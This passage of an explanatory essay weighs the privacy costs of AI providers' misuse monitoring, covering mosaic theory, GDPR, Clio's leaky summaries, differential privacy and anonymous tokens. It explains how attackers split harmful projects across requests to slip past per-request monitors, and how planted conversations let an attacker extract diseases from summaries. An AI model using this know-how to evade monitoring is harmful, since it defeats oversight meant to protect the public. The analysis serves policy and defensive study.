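The table is optimistic because it assumes that each stage's mistakes are independent of the others'. In practice, every model that reads a security tester's conversation may wrongly flag it, so a reviewer needs more information, such as the person's other conversations. Later stages are more accurate partly because they intrude more. If human reviewers opened ten related conversations for each of the 1,529 alarms left after the second review, they would read more than 15,000 conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

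The effect on innocent users also depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only sends the conversation to another model, they may never notice. If it blocks the answer immediately, it interrupts 147,000 conversations, but blocking only after the later reviews would let an attacker collect the answer first.

### A record reveals more than its parts

A monitor that never made a mistake would still need a record of innocent people's requests, and that record is sensitive even if the individual requests are not. American courts have debated the same point under the name "mosaic theory". The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Courts traditionally examined each step of an investigation separately, so if police could lawfully watch a car on a public road for a day, they could do it for a month. Under the mosaic theory, a collection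 of observations can be a search even if no single observation is.

A federal appeals court adopted this reasoning in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), after police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court said that a month of journeys reveals habits and relationships that no single journey does. An observer would learn little from one visit to a doctor, but might suspect a pregnancy if the same person went to a baby supply shop some weeks later.

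The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), mainly because the police had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices, in separate opinions, were also concerned about long-term tracking itself. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. That decision matters for records businesses hold, because an older rule gave people little protection for information they had handed to a company.

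These cases restrict the government and don't stop an AI provider from comparing its own customers' requests. But their reasoning applies to a chat history at least as well as to a car. Someone might ask about a drug's side effects, then about sick pay, then about writing a will. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest a serious illness that the person never mentioned.

The case for stateful monitoring depends on the fact that separate requests can together reveal a plan that none of them states. They can also reveal a diagnosis, a divorce or a job search. A provider that considers the combined record informative enough to expose attackers therefore has to accept that it is more sensitive than its separate entries.

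The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in a 2012 article that courts would struggle to apply the mosaic theory because nobody can say how many observations make a mosaic or which kinds of records to count together. Providers have the same difficulty. A 30-day limit is easy to enforce, but 30 days of questions from someone who uses an assistant all day may reveal more than a year of questions from someone else.

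European law starts from the data instead of the search, and it applies to companies. Two principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most here:

- *Purpose limitation* requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways that are incompatible with them. A provider that stores requests to detect misuse couldn't simply decide to use them for advertising.
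- *Data minimisation* requires the organisation to limit the data to what it needs for those purposes.

Neither principle forbids security monitoring. Under the regulation, preventing fraud and protecting networks are interests that can justify processing data, unless the person's own rights outweigh them. But decomposition makes almost any request potentially relevant, because the provider doesn't know in advance which ordinary questions will be part of a harmful task. "What it needs" could therefore grow to include everything.

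How much user data a monitor keeps depends on its design. The account monitor that keeps only a user's 30 most suspicious prompts holds much less than a full history, though those are the prompts most likely to embarrass an innocent person. Automatically deleting old records or storing scores without text also reduces the data, but makes it harder to decide later whether the suspicion was justified.

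In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that required telecom companies to keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. It did so partly because the law covered people without even an indirect connection to serious crime. The comparison with AI providers is imperfect, because they choose how long to keep data and they store what people wrote, whereas the law made storage mandatory and excluded the content of messages.

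### Does it matter if only software reads the conversations?

One answer to these objections is that a record nobody reads does much less harm than one that people read. A human reviewer might recognise a neighbour or gossip, which software doesn't do. If the software looks only for a few serious kinds of misuse and reports nothing else, most users lose very little privacy. Other ways to stop split attacks, such as refusing more questions from everybody or demanding more identity documents, also burden users.

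US law on sniffer dogs offers a parallel. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed police to walk a drug-detection dog around a lawfully stopped car, reasoning that a sniff reveals only the presence of something nobody has a right to possess. A monitor with a narrow trigger is supposed to work the same way. Justice David Souter dissented because dogs make mistakes, and a false alert exposes innocent people's belongings to a search.

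Souter's objection is stronger against monitors because of the arithmetic above. If only one alarm in 2,200 is correct, an alarm is almost no evidence that the person did anything wrong. Automated review intrudes less only if the later stages are also automated, or if so few alarms reach a human that the intrusion is rare. A system that returns a category and a severity, as OpenAI's does, limits what the company learns from a false alarm, but the innocent customer still has to explain the alarm.

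Full automation creates a different problem, because a person who wants a human to correct a mistake has to let that human see the conversation. The GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software if the effects on them are serious. Losing a work account might be serious enough, depending on the case. Anthropic's business customers resolved the privacy problem by asking for their own staff to review the alarms, but individuals have no staff to do this for them.

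A trigger can also broaden. Software that searches for signs of a weapons project could search the conversations already stored for signs of tax evasion if its instructions were changed. Encryption keys held by the customer make this harder than a written promise does, provided the customer can see what the software searches for and can switch it off.

People may also change their behaviour merely because they know they are being watched. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. People may fear a government more than a company, so monitoring by an AI company could have a smaller effect. But the people most likely to be deterred include those whose requests resemble an attacker's, such as students of chemistry or security.

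### Watching crowds instead of people

A provider could try to avoid individual records by studying only what large groups of users do. Anthropic introduced a system for this, called Clio, in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe four main stages:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
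2. The system turns the descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones together. It discards any group with too few conversations or users. The researchers used a minimum of 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions from each group, along with some from other groups for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. The system removes those that score 2 or lower.

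Suppose Ana asks for help with a letter applying to a bakery in Lyon. The first stage might reduce this to "write a cover letter for a job in food retail". The second groups it with hundreds of similar requests, and the published summary says that users want help applying for jobs, without mentioning Ana, the bakery or Lyon.

Judging requests together can expose some coordinated misuse. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it reported finding a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no individual conversation did. Anthropic says that in ordinary use Clio shows only broad patterns and never analyses a particular person's behaviour. To remove the network, however, Anthropic had to identify the accounts behind it, which requires information that a published summary does not contain.

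An investigator with only those summaries would almost certainly miss a small split project. Its four pieces might concern four different subjects, so they would join four large groups of innocent requests. If they were unusual enough to form their own group, the system would discard it for being too small, under the same rule that protects Ana.

### What leaked from the summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether Clio's summaries conceal individuals. They added 100 invented medical conversations to samples of real ones from WildChat and ran their own copy of Clio on them. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease. The attacker could add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. Guessing from the three known facts alone was right 22% of the time.

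The researchers built Clio from four families of models. In the main comparison, the attacker guessed the disease whenever the summaries didn't reveal it. In a more cautious version, the attacker named a disease only when a summary appeared to reveal it.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always answering | Cautious attacker: share of targets answered | Cautious attacker: share of answers correct |
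|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's summary highlights the result for Qwen, where an attacker can extract the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations. With Claude models, which Anthropic designed Clio to use, the cautious attacker learned 17 diseases out of 100. Because all 17 answers were correct, this is still a serious failure for a system meant to reveal nothing about individuals.

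Leaks were rarer in larger collections of conversations. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Real analyses may cover millions of conversations, so the average user's risk is probably much lower than in the small tests. A low average still leaves some people exposed, and the summaries revealed the illness of two people in a hundred with certainty.

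The final privacy check did not help. Across the four model families, the attacker confidently extracted a disease from 163 summaries. The grading model marked none of these as a violation and gave more than half the best possible score. Its stated reason was often that a summary contained no name and that age and gender were common facts, which overlooks what those facts reveal together. A per-request check fails on split requests for much the same reason.

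The test has important limits because the medical conversations were artificial and the attacker needed to know something about the target and to get conversations into the data. When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. An outside audit in 2026 failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations. They also say that Anthropic has begun to give outside researchers access and to publish summaries, which makes such an attack more attractive.

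### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. In its simplest form, a system satisfies it if, for every possible set of outputs,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. Systems achieve this by adding random noise. A report might say that 1,012 people asked about tax returns when the true number was 1,003, so a reader can't tell whether any particular person was among them.

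The guarantee applies to attackers' conversations as well. Suppose a split project takes four conversations, and an investigator sees only the protected output. Each conversation can change the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the four together can change them by at most e^4ε. The investigator's chance of correctly reporting the project is therefore limited by the chance of reporting one that doesn't exist:

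recall ≤ e^4ε × false alarm rate

| ε for each conversation | Highest possible recall with a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 55% |

With strong protection, the investigator does hardly better than chance, however good the analysis. These are upper limits on recall, which could be much lower in practice. Weakening the protection makes detection possible but exposes innocent users just as much. Differential privacy still allows a provider to notice that thousands more people are asking for a certain kind of help, but it prevents an investigator from learning which people asked or whether their requests include one small project.

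A system called URANIA applies this method to summaries like Clio's. Annamalai and colleagues tested it with ε set to 25 and 50. Both settings are so weak that the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing (e^25 is about 72 billion). The noise still made the attack less reliable. With Claude models, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25, because the noise could put an unrelated disease in a summary. The summaries also became less useful, for instance covering fewer topics. URANIA's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker overall for a person who has had many.

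### Limiting use without naming the user

Some techniques let a provider limit how much each person uses a service without learning who they are. They build on work by the cryptographer David Chaum in the 1980s. An issuer checks that someone is a real customer, then gives that person a fixed number of digital tokens. Each request uses up one token. The provider can verify that the token is genuine and unused, but can't tell who received it from the issuer.

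Chaum's blind signature makes this possible. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by N. The user picks a serial number m and hides it with a random number r:

1. The user sends the issuer m × r^e.
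2. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives m^d × r, and sends back the result.
3. The user divides by r and is left with m^d, a valid signature on m.

As a small example, let N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, and take remainders after dividing by 33. The user computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The user divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check that 14 is a valid signature for 5, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the provider later receives 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the random r prevents anyone from matching the two pairs.

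Tokens would be effective against bulk copying. If each verified person got 50 a day, the Moonshot network that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days would have needed about 600 people. But someone splitting a small project needs only a few tokens. Worse, the provider can no longer group that person's requests, because nothing links one token to another. Sun and colleagues proved their limit on detection for exactly this situation. An investigator who started from one request couldn't find the person's other requests or ban the person.

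Some designs remove anonymity from people who break a rule. A 2006 scheme by Jan Camenisch and colleagues lets a user log in anonymously a set number of times in each period and can expose anyone who goes over the limit. That works for rules about quantity, but a person asking four ordinary questions doesn't break such a rule.

Pseudonyms are a more promising compromise. In a 2024 paper on "personhood credentials", Steven Adler and colleagues proposed that a trusted issuer give each person one credential, which produces a different pseudonym for every service. An AI provider would see the same pseudonym on all of a person's accounts without learning their name. A stateful monitor could then judge that person's requests together, and someone who was banned couldn't return by opening a new account.

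With only a pseudonym, an investigator couldn't tell the police who the person was or check whether they worked for a security company. The investigator also couldn't ask another provider about the same pseudonym, so a project split between two providers would remain hidden. The pseudonym would protect innocent users less than it seems to, because the provider would hold their complete history under it, and people mention their employers, towns and relatives when they ask for help. Together, those details could identify them without a name on the account.

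Cryptographers have also designed credentials that let a separate trustee reveal a user's name under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Police could identify an attacker while the name stayed hidden from the provider's staff. But users would have to trust the trustee to refuse improper demands, and someone would have to decide how much suspicion justifies revealing a name when most alarms are false.
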